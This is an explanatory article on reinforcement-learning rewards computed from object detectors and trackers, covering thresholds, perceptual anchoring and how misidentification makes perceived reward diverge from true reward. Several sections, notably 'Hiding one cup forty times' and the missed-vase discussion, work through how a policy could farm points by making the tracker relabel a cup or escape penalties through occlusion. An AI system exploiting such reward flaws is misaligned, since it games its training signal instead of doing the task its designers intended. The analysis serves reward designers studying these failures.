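# When a specified reward depends on a perception module that can misidentify objects

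## What is a reward written over perceived objects?

Reinforcement learning trains machines by trial and error. The machine that acts, called the agent, may be a robot arm, a vehicle or a program that draws pictures. It chooses its actions using a policy, now usually a neural network that takes in sensor readings and outputs the next action. As the agent acts, another program computes a numerical reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions with high rewards become more likely.

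Many rewards are rules about objects, for example one point for each cup in a bin. Such a rule is easy to apply in a simulator, which stores the position of every cup. In a real kitchen, the reward program has only camera images, so a perception module must first identify the cups in them. The module sometimes misidentifies objects, but the program still calculates the reward from the module's list of objects.

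### From camera to number

Computing the reward starts with a detector, a model that finds objects in an image and gives each one a location, a class such as "cup" and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The location is either a bounding box, which is a rectangle around the object, or a mask, which marks the object's own pixels. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) describes a current detector from Meta. A user types a short phrase such as "yellow school bus", and the model returns a mask for every object in the picture that fits. Its confidence score is the product of two estimates: the probability that the picture contains any such object, and the probability that this particular region shows one, given that the picture does.

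A designer then picks a threshold, and the program drops every detection below it. This threshold has no natural value. Carion and colleagues evaluate their model only on detections above 0.5, to imitate practical use. *GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023), which checks the output of image generators, keeps its detector's default of 0.3 for most checks but uses 0.9 for counting, because the detector reported too many low-confidence boxes when a picture held several objects of one kind. *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026), which builds on SAM 3, lets a weak detection produce a box, but the part of the system that links frames can use the detection as evidence only if it scores at least 0.2. The same photograph can therefore yield different lists of objects under different thresholds.

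A single frame does not show whether the cup now in the bin is the one that was there a second ago. The system therefore needs a tracker, a program that links detections over time and gives each presumed object an identity number that it keeps from frame to frame. In SAM 3, the tracker moves each mask from the previous frame to its probable new place, while the detector searches the new frame independently. The system then matches the two sets of masks by how much they overlap. A detection that matches no existing track starts a new one with a new number, and the system suppresses a track that too rarely matches a detection. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), which monitors robots for failures, by contrast runs its detector only on the first frame and uses a tracker for the rest of the episode, so a cup that arrived later would get no number. Because even a good track number does not permanently identify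 one physical cup, roboticists keep a further record, called an anchor, for that purpose.

Robots also need the positions of objects in space. *RoboAware* (2026) looks up the distance of each pixel inside a mask in a depth image, converts the pixels to the robot's coordinates, removes stray points and returns a centre and an extent. If the mask is empty, the depth readings disagree or the description could fit more than one object, it returns a failure message instead of a position. A reward program that receives this message still has to return a number for that step, even if it is zero.

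Once the objects' positions are known, code can test relations like "left of", "on" and "inside" geometrically. GenEval compares the centres of two bounding boxes and accepts that one object is to the left of another only if the centres are separated by a minimum distance, which is proportional to the size of the boxes. A simple test for "inside the bin" might check whether the centre of the cup's box falls within the bin's box. In a flat image, a cup that the gripper is holding in front of the bin would also pass this test. The rule itself runs only after all these steps, and it is usually the shortest piece of code in the chain.

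### The true reward and the perceived reward

Let s be the state of the world, including its recent history, since a tracker depends on earlier frames. Let r be the rule and p the perception module. The true reward, r(s), is the value the rule would assign if every object were identified correctly. The perceived reward, r(p(s)), is the value the rule assigns to the perception module's output.

Suppose a robot earns one point for each distinct cup it puts in a bin and loses five points for touching a vase. The table shows two moments from one episode, with confidence scores in brackets and a threshold of 0.5.

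| Frame | In the room | In the perception module's output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | White cup in the bin | cup-21 (0.93), inside bin |
| 1 | Blue cup in the bin | cup-22 (0.90), inside bin |
| 1 | Vase on the table, nothing touching it | vase-5 (0.88), no contact |
| 2 | White cup in the bin | cup-21 (0.93), inside bin |
| 2 | Blue cup in the bin | cup-23 (0.90), inside bin |
| 2 | Vase on the table, gripper against it | cup-24 (0.57), contact |

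In the first frame the module identifies every object correctly, and the true and perceived totals are both 2. Then the arm swings across the bin and briefly hides the blue cup. The tracker loses the cup and gives it a new number when it reappears. The gripper comes to rest against the vase, covering half of it, and the detector classifies the visible half as a cup. The true total is now 2 − 5 = −3, but the perceived total is 3, because the rule has counted three different cup numbers inside the bin (21, 22 and 23) and no contact with anything labeled a vase.

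Training uses only the perceived total. Johannsmeier and Narang (2026), in *PAKT*, a framework for teaching robots assembly work, write the aim of training in the standard way, as finding the policy π with the highest value of

J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ rₜ ],

where E is an average over the episodes that the policy produces, rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ is a number a little below 1 (0.97 in their experiments) that makes early reward count for more than late reward. The robot's memory holds, for each step, an observation, an action, the reward and the next observation. If a perception module computes the reward, then rₜ in this formula is r(p(sₜ)), and r(sₜ) appears nowhere in the memory or in the update. Two policies with equal perceived totals are equally good as far as the algorithm is concerned, even if one of them fills the bin and the other knocks over the vase.

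It also follows that changing the detector changes the reward, even if the rule stays the same. In *Dynamic Object Masks as Goal Representations for Visual Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Shahriar, Wang and colleagues (2025) rewarded a robot arm according to the share of its camera image that the target's mask filled, which grows as the arm gets closer. The arm learned to reach its targets within 60,000 steps with a detector called Detic, but never did with another called Grounding DINO. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, because the same mask also showed the policy which object was the target, so a bad detector harmed both the reward and the policy's input.

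Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors*, give some idea of how often the two rewards part company on real equipment. Their robot searches shelves for a toy pineapple or a toy duck with a camera on its wrist. At each step the reward is

R = 0.5 × r_dist + 0.3 × r_area + 10 × r_overlap.

The first term rises towards 0.5 as the centre of the detected box nears a target region in the image, and the second grows with the size of the mask, up to 0.3. The third adds 10 points once the mask overlaps the target region by more than a tenth. When the detector finds several candidates, a colour filter picks one. A single false mask with enough overlap therefore adds more reward than twelve steps of perfect scores on the first two terms.

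Since the toy is always out of view at the start, Hu and colleagues treated any reward above 5 in the first 30 percent of an episode as a sign of a false detection. By this test, 2.7 percent of the recorded episodes were faulty for the pineapple and 68.8 percent for the duck, on the same bookshelf. The test is rough because it would also count a lucky early find as a false detection. The noisy reward did not ruin the training. The robot scored 81 percent on the study's measure of search quality for the duck, compared with 92 percent for the pineapple.

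### Counting the errors

A false positive is a report of an object or event that is absent, and a false negative is a failure to report one that is present. Suppose the cup robot opens its gripper over the bin 200 times, and a person checks each time whether a cup went in.

| | Program reports a cup | Program reports no cup |
|---|---|---|
| A cup went in | 40 | 10 (false negatives) |
| No cup went in | 8 (false positives) | 142 |

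Precision is the share of reports that are correct, here 40 out of 48, or 83 percent. Recall is the share of real events that the program reports, here 40 out of 50, or 80 percent. A higher threshold usually raises precision and lowers recall, which is why GenEval could not use one threshold for everything. The robot's perceived total from cups is 48 and its true total is 50, so a designer who compared only the totals would miss the 18 errors, which are 8 false reports and 10 missed events.

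Current detectors still make many such errors when users can ask for anything (an open vocabulary). On a benchmark of everyday noun phrases, Carion and colleagues use a score that combines mask quality with the ability to tell whether the named thing is present. SAM 3 scores 54.1, the best earlier detector they tested scores 24.6, and people score an estimated 72.8.

### Where such rewards are in use

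In robotics, researchers increasingly have language models write the reward. *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis* (Yu, Gileadi and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to turn an instruction in everyday language into the settings of a reward function. In simulation, the function used the objects' true positions. On the real robot, a detector found the object in the image, a program fitted a three-dimensional box to the depth points within the object's mask, and the reward function used that box to represent the object. The system continually replanned its movements and trained no policy, so an error in the box could spoil a movement but could not become part of a learned policy.

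*AnyTask* (2025) gives a language model a numbered list of simulated objects ("apple's object id is 1") and has it write a Python reward function that uses those numbers. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) gives the model a list of objects with their three-dimensional positions and forbids it to invent others. Patel, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *A Real-to-Sim-to-Real Approach to Robotic Manipulation...*, overlay numbered points on a photograph of shoes, boxes and racks. A vision-language model writes the reward in terms of these points and must infer which points belong to which object. The policy then trains in a simulated copy of the scene.

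When a robot is trained in simulation, the reward program can have exact data on the objects it was given. Perception errors arise before training, when software copies the real scene into the simulator, or after it, when the real robot has to find the objects again.

Reward machines, which give rewards for sequences of detected events, need a labelling function that determines whether statements such as "a pedestrian is crossing" are true in a given state of the environment. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, point out that a self-driving car has to judge whether such statements are true from obstructed cameras and laser scanners. Their agents train on correct rewards but without access to the true labels, so the experiments test uncertainty about what has happened rather than the effect of incorrect rewards. *Task-Oriented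 Grasping Using Reinforcement Learning with a Contextual Reward Machine* (2025) uses a reward machine to give a robot hand one reward for approaching an object and another for gripping it.

Image generators offer the most direct use of detectors, because the picture is the only thing to score. In *T2I-R1*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025) run a detector on each generated picture and reward the presence of the objects the user requested. If the request gives a number, they compare it with the number of detections. If it gives a spatial relation, the reward is 0.6 times a score for the relation plus 0.4 times the share of requested objects detected. For "a cup to the left of a vase", a picture with both objects clearly apart and in the right order gets a reward of 1, and one with the order reversed gets 0.4.

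*A Goal-Oriented Approach for Active Object Detection with Exploration-Exploitation Balance* (2025) uses a detector's confidence score as the reward, without the rule. A moving camera looks for the position that gives the highest confidence score for a red LEGO brick.

### Explicit rules and learned reward models

Most of these rewards are explicit rules over detections. The detector is itself a trained network, but it outputs a list of objects that a person can read, so someone can check in a log that cup-23 earned a point. A learned reward model is a trained network that scores behaviour directly, for example from camera frames and an instruction. It may well distinguish a cup from a vase internally, but it produces no list of objects. In the notation above, r and p have merged into one network whose output is the perceived reward. The true reward is still the reward that the behaviour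 would receive under the instruction if every object were identified correctly.

*Rewarding DINO* (2026) is a model of this kind. Its training set has 24 simulated tasks that come in variants, such as opening and closing a door, so the image alone does not determine the reward and the network must use the instruction. The model also estimates its confidence in each reward, because its predictions get worse when something blocks the view. *Large Reward Models* (2026) uses vision-language models to score robots and uses the scores to improve policies on real hardware.

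Success classifiers are a simpler variety. Johannsmeier and Narang train one for each assembly task on about 1,500 images of success and 3,000 of failure, and give a reward of 1 whenever its score exceeds 0.85. For inserting a memory module into a computer's mainboard, they deliberately include failures in which the module touches the wrong slot. The classifier's output doesn't identify the slot, so its ability to distinguish the right slot from its neighbour depends on examples like these.

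Ghosh and colleagues compared an explicit judge, GenEval's rules, with a learned one, CLIPScore, using human verdicts on 1,200 images. CLIPScore is a single number from a network that measures how well a picture fits a sentence. GenEval matched the human verdicts 83 percent of the time and CLIPScore 80 percent, while pairs of people agreed 88 percent of the time. GenEval was 22 points better at counting, and CLIPScore was slightly better at single objects and colours, helped by a cut-off tuned separately for each task. GenEval's output also identified what was missing from a picture. It was less reliable on clip art and on overlapping objects of the same kind, which the detector sometimes merged into one box. The comparison dates from 2023, so the figures are a poor guide to the size of the gap today. Designers often combine the two kinds of judge. Jiang and colleagues, for example, average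 their detector's score with those of several learned models, including one that predicts which pictures people will prefer.

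## How does a robot keep a name tied to the same physical object?

In the example of the cups and the vase, the blue cup earned a second point because the tracker gave it a new number after the arm briefly hid it. Robots that plan with symbols face the same difficulty. A planner may issue the command "pick up cup-22", but the program that steers the arm works from a region of pixels, so the robot needs a way to make sure that the region shows cup-22 and not the cup beside it. *Anchoring Symbols to Sensor Data* (Coradeschi and Saffiotti, 2000) gave the first general definition of this task, under the name anchoring. Anchoring means creating and maintaining the link between a symbol and the percepts that come from the same physical object. A percept is a bundle of measurements that the program assumes to come from one object. The paper's two test cases were an unmanned aircraft watching traffic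 and a robot finding its way around an office.

Anchoring is narrower than the symbol grounding problem, which Stevan Harnad set out in 1990 and which concerns how symbols of any kind get their meaning. *A Review of Past and Future Trends in Perceptual Anchoring* (Coradeschi and Loutfi, 2008) limits anchoring to symbols for physical objects, such as "cup-22", and leaves symbols like "blue" and "difficult" to the wider problem. Anchoring is harder in one respect, because the link between name and object has to last. The name must still refer to the same cup after the cup moves, turns or disappears behind a box, a requirement that doesn't arise for a program that only labels single pictures.

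None of the studies in this section trained a robot to maximise a reward. They covered planning and action, and dealt with errors from sensor noise, obstructed views and drift. Their results therefore describe scenes that experimenters arranged, not situations that a robot would learn to seek out if perception errors there increased its reward.

### What an anchor contains

An anchoring system works with names for individual objects, such as cup-22, and with predicates, such as "blue" or "large". From the sensors it gets percepts, each with attributes, which are measurable properties like colour, size and position. The predicate grounding relation connects the words to the measurements:

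g ⊆ P × Φ × D(Φ)

Here P is the set of predicates, Φ is the set of attributes, and D(Φ) is the set of values they can take. The relation lists which values count as which predicate. *Semantic Relational Object Tracking* (Persson, Zuidberg Dos Martires and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which a percept counts as red if the sixth bar in its colour histogram is the tallest.

The anchor, written α(t), is a record of one object at time t. It contains the object's symbol, a percept, and a signature, which is the best current estimate of the object's properties. Because the record has a time index, the program can replace the percept with a newer one and revise the signature while keeping the same symbol.

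Coradeschi and Saffiotti's original scheme has three functions. The find function takes a symbol and a description, such as "cup-22, a blue cup", and looks for a match. In the version Coradeschi and Loutfi describe, it searches existing anchors first, then current percepts. The track function updates an anchor while the object stays in view, and reacquire updates it when the object reappears. *Maintaining Coherent Perceptual Information Using Anchoring* (Loutfi, Coradeschi and Saffiotti, 2005) extended the scheme for robots that also have to record objects nobody has asked about, so that sensor data can start the process. When a percept fits no existing anchor, the acquire function creates a new one with an arbitrary name. Later systems often merge track and reacquire, since both bring an existing anchor up to date.

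The system also has to forget. Coradeschi and Loutfi give each anchor a "life" value, which falls whenever the object should be in view but no percept of it turns up. When the value runs out, the program deletes the anchor. Suppose that life starts at 1 and falls by 0.2 for each second without a percept. The blue cup might then have this history:

| Second | At the bin | What the program does | Record for cup-22 |
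|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The blue cup arrives | Acquire: no anchor fits, so it creates one | Position 40 cm, life 1.0 |
| 1 | The cup slides a little | Track: it stores the new percept | Position 42 cm, life 1.0 |
| 2 to 4 | The arm hides the cup | It finds no percept that fits | Position 42 cm, life 0.4 |
| 5 | The cup is visible again | Reacquire: colour, size and position fit | Position 43 cm, life 1.0 |
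| 6 | The planner asks for "the blue cup" | Find: it returns cup-22 | No change |

If the arm had stayed in the way for two more seconds, the life value would have reached zero, and acquire would have given the same cup a new name, cup-23. A slower decline would prevent that, but the system would then take longer to delete the anchor for a cup that somebody had taken away. Coradeschi and Loutfi call their rule simple and say it is not clear, even in principle, when a system should delete an anchor.

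In one illustration of the scheme, a robot patrolled corridors and inspected rubbish bins with a camera and an electronic nose. It created anchors for two bins and stored their smells. When it later saw one of them again, the vision program called the new percept Gar-27, but the anchor kept the name Gar-1 and the stored smell. Someone then added a third bin and later took it away, and the life value of that bin's anchor slowly fell until the anchor disappeared.

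### When the description fits badly, or fits too much

All of these functions depend on matching. A match is complete if the robot has observed every property in the description and they all fit. It is partial if everything observed so far fits but some property is unobserved or its reading is unreliable. A gas bottle seen from behind is a partial match for "a gas bottle with a yellow mark", because the mark may be on the other side.

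It also matters whether the description is indefinite, like "a red cup", which any red cup satisfies, or definite, like "the cup in my office", which is meant for one object. *Perceptual Anchoring of Symbols for Action* (Coradeschi and Saffiotti, 2001) added partial matching and indefinite descriptions to the theory. Reacquire always uses a definite description, since it looks for the same object the robot saw before. This is awkward when other objects look the same.

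Broxvall, Coradeschi and colleagues (2004), in *Have another look*, sorted the possible outcomes into five cases.

| Candidates in view | Indefinite ("a cup") | Definite ("the cup") |
|---|---|---|
| 1. None | Search elsewhere, then report failure | Search elsewhere, then report failure |
| 2. Partial matches only | Collect more information | Collect more information |
| 3. One complete match | Use it | Use it |
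| 4. One complete match and some partial ones | Use the complete match | Use it, or rule out the others first |
| 5. Several complete matches | Use any of them | Make the description more precise |

More looking can help in the second and fourth cases, because the robot has not yet observed some property that the description mentions. In the fifth case it has observed them all. If two cups are both blue and ten centimetres tall, a picture from the other side of the table will only confirm that both fit "the blue cup, ten centimetres tall", because the description contains nothing that distinguishes them.

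Broxvall and colleagues left open how to improve the description. Coradeschi and Loutfi report one way, asking the user, though a reward program usually has nobody to ask. Given a request for a green bin, their system found two and had the user choose between the one behind the red ball to the left and the one behind it to the right. It then added the chosen relation to the description and found a single match.

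The scheme also assumes that the percepts are correct. Broxvall and colleagues mention a vision system mistaking a reflection for a coloured mark. The robot could then find a single complete match, which the scheme does not check further, and go to the wrong bottle.

### Planning a second look

For the recoverable cases, Broxvall and colleagues had the robot stop its main plan and make a small plan for finding out which object was which. Suppose the robot is looking for b1, a green gas bottle with a mark, and sees two green bottles with no visible marks. The program lists three hypotheses, that only the first bottle has a mark, that only the second does, or that neither does. It assigns them degrees of possibility of 1.0, 1.0 and 0.5, which are not probabilities and need not add up to 1. A cautious version also includes the hypothesis that both bottles have marks, in which case the robot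 should choose neither.

The planner then searches for a sequence of movements and observations that will rule out all but one hypothesis. The plan branches after each observation. With one bottle and three viewpoints, the plan sends the robot to the first viewpoint. If a mark is visible there, the program ties b1 to the bottle. If not, the robot moves to the next viewpoint. If it has seen no mark after the third, the program concludes that this bottle is not b1. The program may tie a name to a bottle only after eliminating every other candidate, and the main plan then resumes.

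The team tried this on a wheeled robot with a colour camera in a room with gas bottles. In one test, the robot couldn't see the bottle from where it started, so it searched the room until it could. In another, the mark was on the far side of the bottle, and the robot drove around to look for it. In a harder test, the robot had to pick out the marked one of two bottles, leave the room and come back. By then its estimate of its own position had drifted too far for it to tell the bottles apart by location, so it inspected both and found the mark again.

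The last test used two identical bottles, but it differed from the hopeless fifth case because the description also included a position. Drift had made the position unreliable, so both bottles matched only partially. The planner had the robot correct its estimate of its own location, after which the stored position was enough to pick the right bottle. Broxvall and colleagues report that the robot succeeded in these scenarios but don't give the number of trials, so the tests show that the method can work but give little evidence of how often. In a follow-up, *Recovery Planning for Ambiguous Cases in Perceptual Anchoring* (2005), the team used an electronic nose as well as the camera.

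### Keeping several explanations open

The methods described so far commit to one answer about which percept belongs to which name. Elfring, van den Dries and colleagues (2013) delay this decision in *Semantic world modeling using probabilistic multiple hypothesis anchoring*. Their system uses multiple-hypothesis tracking, which keeps a tree of possible explanations for the detections. Each detection may come from a known object, a new one, or no object at all. Later frames make some branches more probable than others, and the system removes the least probable ones.

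The tree grows quickly. With two known cups and two detections, there are 14 ways to explain a single frame if no cup can account for both detections. After five such frames there are more than half a million combinations, not counting the extra options that new objects create. The program has to prune the tree, and if it prunes the correct explanation, it can't recover it. Persson and colleagues gave this growth as their reason for keeping probabilistic reasoning in a separate module. Wong, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez, in *Data Association for Semantic World Modeling*, used other ways to match detections to objects and got comparable quality in a fraction of the computing time.

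Persson and colleagues trained a model to match new percepts to existing anchors. For each pair, their program calculates five similarity scores between 0 and 1, for class, colour, position, size and time since the last sighting. The position score is e⁻ᵈ, where d is the distance between the old and new positions. If d is in metres, a cup that reappears ten centimetres away scores 0.90. The class score is 0 whenever the two labels differ, so a cup that the detector briefly labels a vase scores 0 for class even if everything else matches.

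People then judged whether the new percept was the same object as the old one, in scenes that included partly hidden objects, lookalikes, and objects that vanished and came back. This produced 5,400 labelled comparisons. A classifier trained on 70 percent of them was right on 96.4 percent of the rest. Without the time score, accuracy fell by 0.4 percentage points. A robot makes many such comparisons, and if the errors were independent, it would get ten in a row right only about 69 percent of the time. The random split put data from the same recording sessions in both the training and test sets, so accuracy in an unfamiliar room could be lower.

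### Reasoning about objects that nobody can see

A robot cannot use similarity scores alone to track an object that moves while out of sight. In one demonstration by Persson and colleagues, a hand covered an apple, moved it and let go. With matching alone, the system lost track of apple-1 and registered the same apple as apple-3. The team then added a module that estimates where hidden objects could be. When an object vanishes, the module searches for something nearby that could be covering it, and moves the hidden object's estimated position along with the cover. With this addition, the system identified the apple as apple-1 when it reappeared.

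The same system kept track of a small block hidden under one of three identical larger blocks while someone shuffled the larger blocks, as in the shell game. In another scene, a hand hiding ball-1 also held a second ball, and the second ball came into view first. The system correctly named it ball-2, but the task was easier because the two balls looked different.

This version could pass only the average of an object's possible positions back to the anchors. If a ball may be under a mug on the left or a box on the right, the average is an empty spot on the table between them. Zuidberg Dos Martires, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Symbolic Learning and Reasoning with Noisy Data for Probabilistic Anchoring*, let the anchor hold many possible positions and compare a new percept with the nearest one. They covered the camera while a ball went under one of three objects, so the system had no evidence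 about which. As someone shuffled the objects, the system kept the ball's possible positions on them, and when the ball reappeared, it recognised it as ball-1.

They also had the system learn its rules about hiding from examples. An earlier hand-written rule accepted any higher object within a distance of 0.3 as a possible cover. The learned rule gives a probability that falls with the distance D:

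P = 1 / (1 + e^(16.9D − 0.8))

This comes to 0.69 at a distance of 0, 0.29 at 0.1 and about 0.01 at 0.3. One more rule, written by hand, let the system follow a ball under a mug that was itself under a box. These are all demonstrations in a few chosen scenes, with no success rates reported.

*Maintaining a Reliable World Model using Action-aware Perceptual Anchoring* (Liang, Choi and Kwok, 2021) describes a system that uses records of actions. After "insert the plug into the case", the system attaches the plug's anchor to the case's anchor, and the two then move together. Liang, Choi and Kwok measured its performance on 1,371 simulated videos in which a small golden ball is visible, hidden, contained in a cone or carried around inside one. The score is the area where the predicted and true boxes around the ball overlap, divided by the total area the two boxes cover.

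| | Liang and colleagues' rules | OPNet, a trained network | Simple heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball visible | 88.7% | 89.0% | 88.0% |
| Ball carried out of sight | 68.3% | 56.0% | 51.9% |
| All situations | 84.7% | 82.4% | 75.7% |
| All situations, with perfect detections | 96.3% | 87.1% | 82.9% |

The advantage is largest where the ball is out of sight and moving. Better reasoning explains only part of it, because the rules also received the dataset's annotations of when a cone had covered something. Perfect detections raised the rules' score by almost 12 points, so a good part of the remaining error came from the detector. One weakness that would matter for a reward is that the method infers attachment from the action. If an insertion failed and the camera did not detect the failure, the record could still place the plug in the case.

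Liang and colleagues also changed how the system handles brief false detections. An anchor starts with a confidence of 0 and gains a little each time a detection matches it. On a real robot arm assembling a gearbox, each match added 0.05, and the system kept an object that had disappeared from view only if its anchor had reached 0.5. The system therefore dropped false detections that appeared for only a few frames, but it would also drop a real object that was visible only briefly. In one of the simulated videos, the ball was visible in a single frame, and the system gave no position for it.

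### Identical objects and long absences

In anchoring terms, SAM 3's tracker performs the track and acquire functions. Those two functions are not enough to handle a request for "the cup that was in the box" or to determine which of two identical cups has come back after ten minutes.

*The Dynamic Anchoring Agent* (Yi, Günther and Hertzberg, 2024) addresses such cases with a scene graph, which is a network of objects connected by relations such as "inside". Multiple-hypothesis tracking first turns the detections into short tracks. A second program then assigns each track to a name by comparing both appearance and relations. If two containers look the same but only one had cup-1 inside, the container that comes back with cup-1 is probably that one. The program also checks for contradictions, such as a cup being in two containers at once. If a newly named container seems to hold the contents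 of a lost one, the program merges the two names.

They tested this on simulated scenes with two containers and two cups that moved in and out of view. The simulated detector missed each visible object 40 percent of the time. As the recordings grew from 500 to 2,000 steps, plain multiple-hypothesis tracking became much worse at keeping identities apart, while the full system lost only a little accuracy. The scenes suited the method because one cup always sat inside a container, which gave the system a relation to use. Two identical cups side by side on an open table would give the scene graph much less information. If they swapped places unseen, both their appearance and their relations could fit the wrong names.

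## What does each kind of identification error do to the reward?

A robot that plans with a wrong anchor may reach for the wrong cup. If a reward rule uses the same anchor, the robot may earn points for something it didn't do, or earn nothing for something it did. The outcome depends on the kind of error and the form of the rule.

*Using Domain Knowledge to Correct Anchoring Errors in a Cognitive Architecture* (Mininger and Laird, 2019) sorts anchoring errors into five types. The robot in the paper carried out tasks without receiving a reward, but the effect of each error on a reward can be worked out from the inputs to the reward rule.

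### Five errors and four kinds of rule

A false anchor is a record of an object that does not exist, usually caused by sensor noise. A missing anchor occurs when an object the robot knows about has no record, for example because something blocks the view. Often the robot itself blocks it. In an assembly test in *Improving Object Permanence using Agent Actions and Reasoning* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), the part in the robot's gripper blocked its camera, and the detector lost the objects around it.

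A misidentified anchor arises when the tracker fails to match a percept to the object's existing anchor and creates a new one, as when the blue cup anchored as cup-22 got a new anchor, cup-23. The last two types come from errors in segmentation, the step that divides an image into objects. A merged anchor covers several objects, while fragmented anchors split one object across several records. *Taking Apart and Putting Together* (Gardenal, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an everyday cause of fragmentation, in which a hand holding a pen covers the pen's middle and splits the tracker's mask in two.

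The table shows how the five errors affect four reward rules. The count gives one point for each distinct cup put in the bin, the relation gives reward while any cup is on the table, the persistent goal gives reward if one particular cup is in the bin, and the prohibition subtracts points for touching the vase.

| Error | Count of distinct cups | "A cup is on the table" | "Cup-22 is in the bin" | "Never touch the vase" |
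|---|---|---|---|---|
| False anchor | Pays for a cup that isn't there | Pays while the table is empty | Usually no change, since the false cup has another name | Penalises contact with empty space |
| Missing anchor | Leaves out a real cup | Pays nothing for a cup that is there | Withholds the pay | Removes the penalty |
| Misidentified anchor | Pays again for the same cup | No change | Withholds the pay, because the cup has a new name | Removes the penalty if the rule names vase-5, but not if it covers any vase |
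| Merged anchor | Pays once for two cups | Can go either way, because one box covers both objects | Withholds the pay if cup-22 disappears into another cup's record | Removes the penalty if the vase becomes part of a "cup" |
| Fragmented anchors | Pays twice for one cup | Usually no change | May follow only a part, such as the handle | May penalise one touch twice |

The errors in the count column can cancel out. If two of three cups merge into one record and the third splits into two, the total of three is right, but no record matches one whole cup. Owusu and Sheshappanavar (2026), in *Object Counting Across Modalities*, a survey of counting methods, point out that researchers mostly judge counting systems by the average gap between the reported and true totals. In this example, that gap would be zero.

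Two other errors fall outside the five types. The tracker can swap the names of two cups that pass close to each other. The count stays correct, but the persistent goal now gives reward for the wrong cup. Mininger and Laird acknowledge that their system can't detect a swap. The detector can also give a correctly tracked object the wrong class, as when it labelled the half-hidden vase a cup. It can misclassify objects of a kind it never learned, too.

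### Missed cups and missed vases

Suppose a detector misses each object 10 percent of the time. On average, a robot that puts ten cups in the bin then earns 9 points instead of 10, and a robot that touches the vase ten times loses 45 points instead of 50. The error with the cups is easier to notice, because somebody watching the training can see that the robot did the work and earned too little, which is a reason to look for a fault. The missing vase penalties are harder to notice because the log would also show fewer penalties if the robot were more careful.

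The misses are also unlikely to be spread evenly, because a gripper touching a vase often blocks the detector's view of it. If the gripper touches the vase in 1 percent of frames, and the detector misses the vase in 80 percent of those frames and in no others, it finds the vase in 99.2 percent of all frames, but the rule imposes only one in five of the penalties it should.

Failing to detect an object can remove a penalty if the code handles missing objects in the simplest way. For example, a rule that subtracts five points when a vase touches the gripper subtracts nothing when the list of detected objects contains no vase. The designer has to add a separate case for a vase that should be in the list but isn't.

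False anchors do less harm when the rule is a prohibition. If the module detects a vase that isn't there, the robot may avoid an empty part of the table, which wastes time but breaks nothing. When the reward counts cups, a false anchor rewards the robot for work it hasn't done. Using a single confidence threshold for both rules is therefore a poor choice. The designer might want a high threshold for cups, to keep out false anchors, and a low one for vases, to avoid missing any.

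### Hiding one cup forty times

The lost cup from the first example earned the robot one extra point. The following hypothetical figures show how such points add up.

Suppose one cup is in the bin, the rule pays one point for each distinct cup number it finds there, and the tracker gives the cup a new number 10 percent of the time when the arm hides it. Each hiding is then worth 0.1 points on average, and 40 hidings are worth

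40 × 0.1 = 4 points,

as much as putting four more cups in the bin. The true reward for the 40 hidings is zero. Luck has little to do with it: the chance that all 40 hidings earn nothing is 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5 percent.

Whether hiding cups earns more points than binning them depends on how long each takes. If the robot needs 20 seconds to bin a cup and 2 seconds to pass its arm over the bin, the two earn points at the same rate. Hiding earns more if the pass is quicker or the tracker is worse. Hiding can also earn points indefinitely, whereas binning stops earning them once the last cup is in the bin.

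*When Should the Count Change?* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the number of objects visible now, the number of distinct objects seen so far, and the number of completed events. When a mug disappears behind something and comes back, the first number falls and rises again, and the other two should stay the same. Rewarding the number of cups visible in the bin at the end of the episode would remove the problem, because a single cup would earn one point however often the arm had hidden it. But that rule would miss any cup lying underneath another, which is a reason to count identities in the first place.

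Counting distinct objects in video is still hard for general-purpose models. On the distinct-object questions in the benchmark Liu and colleagues used, people scored 94.5 out of 100, while Gemini-3-Flash scored 36.5 and GPT-5.4 scored 30.9. Liu and colleagues' own model, trained for counting, scored 47.6. The comparison leaves out the newest models, so it may understate what is possible now.

The 10 percent figure has a rough counterpart in robotics. In *Bring My Cup! Personalizing Vision-Language-Action Models with Visual Attentive Prompting*, Lee, Mo and Han (2025) had simulated robots handle one person's belongings among similar objects. They hid the target completely for up to six camera frames and checked whether the tracker found the right object again. On one robot, the tracker did so in 99.8 percent of episodes with no hiding, 89.8 percent after 5.3 seconds and 65.5 percent after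 8 seconds.

If every failure gave the object a new number, gaining four extra points would take about 40 hidings of 5.3 seconds each (three and a half minutes in total) or 12 hidings of 8 seconds each (about a minute and a half). Some failures may instead have attached the old number to a lookalike, which would not raise a count. The number of missed frames seems to matter more than how long the object is hidden. A second robot, whose camera took pictures more often, showed almost the same decline per frame, so its tracker fell to 64 percent after only 4.8 seconds.

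### How often trackers lose an identity

Researchers who compare trackers report three main figures, the first of which is the number of identity switches. *HOTA* (Luiten, Ošep and colleagues, 2020) defines a switch as the tracker wrongly swapping two identities, or losing a track and restarting it under a different identity.

The second, IDF1, measures how much of the time each object carries the right identity. *MOTChallenge* (2020), which describes a widely used set of tracking tests, explains the calculation. It first pairs each real object with the track that overlaps it longest, with no track used twice. A detection counts as correct only if it belongs to the paired track. Then

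IDF1 = 2 × IDTP / (2 × IDTP + IDFP + IDFN),

where IDTP is the number of correct detections, IDFP the number of detections with a wrong identity or no real object behind them, and IDFN the number of real appearances without a correct detection.

HOTA, the third, combines detection accuracy, which measures whether the tracker found the objects, with association accuracy, which measures whether it kept each object's identity consistent over time. HOTA takes the square root of the product of the two scores at each of 19 thresholds for how closely a predicted box must fit the real one, then averages the results.

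A cup is visible for 100 frames. The tracker detects it in every frame with a perfect box but labels it cup-22 for 60 frames and cup-23 for the other 40, which is one identity switch. IDF1 is 120 / (120 + 40 + 40), or 0.60. Detection accuracy is 1 and association accuracy is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.52, so HOTA is 0.72. If the switch happens in the last frame instead, IDF1 and HOTA both rise to 0.99. In both cases, a reward that counts distinct cups gives 2 points instead of 1.

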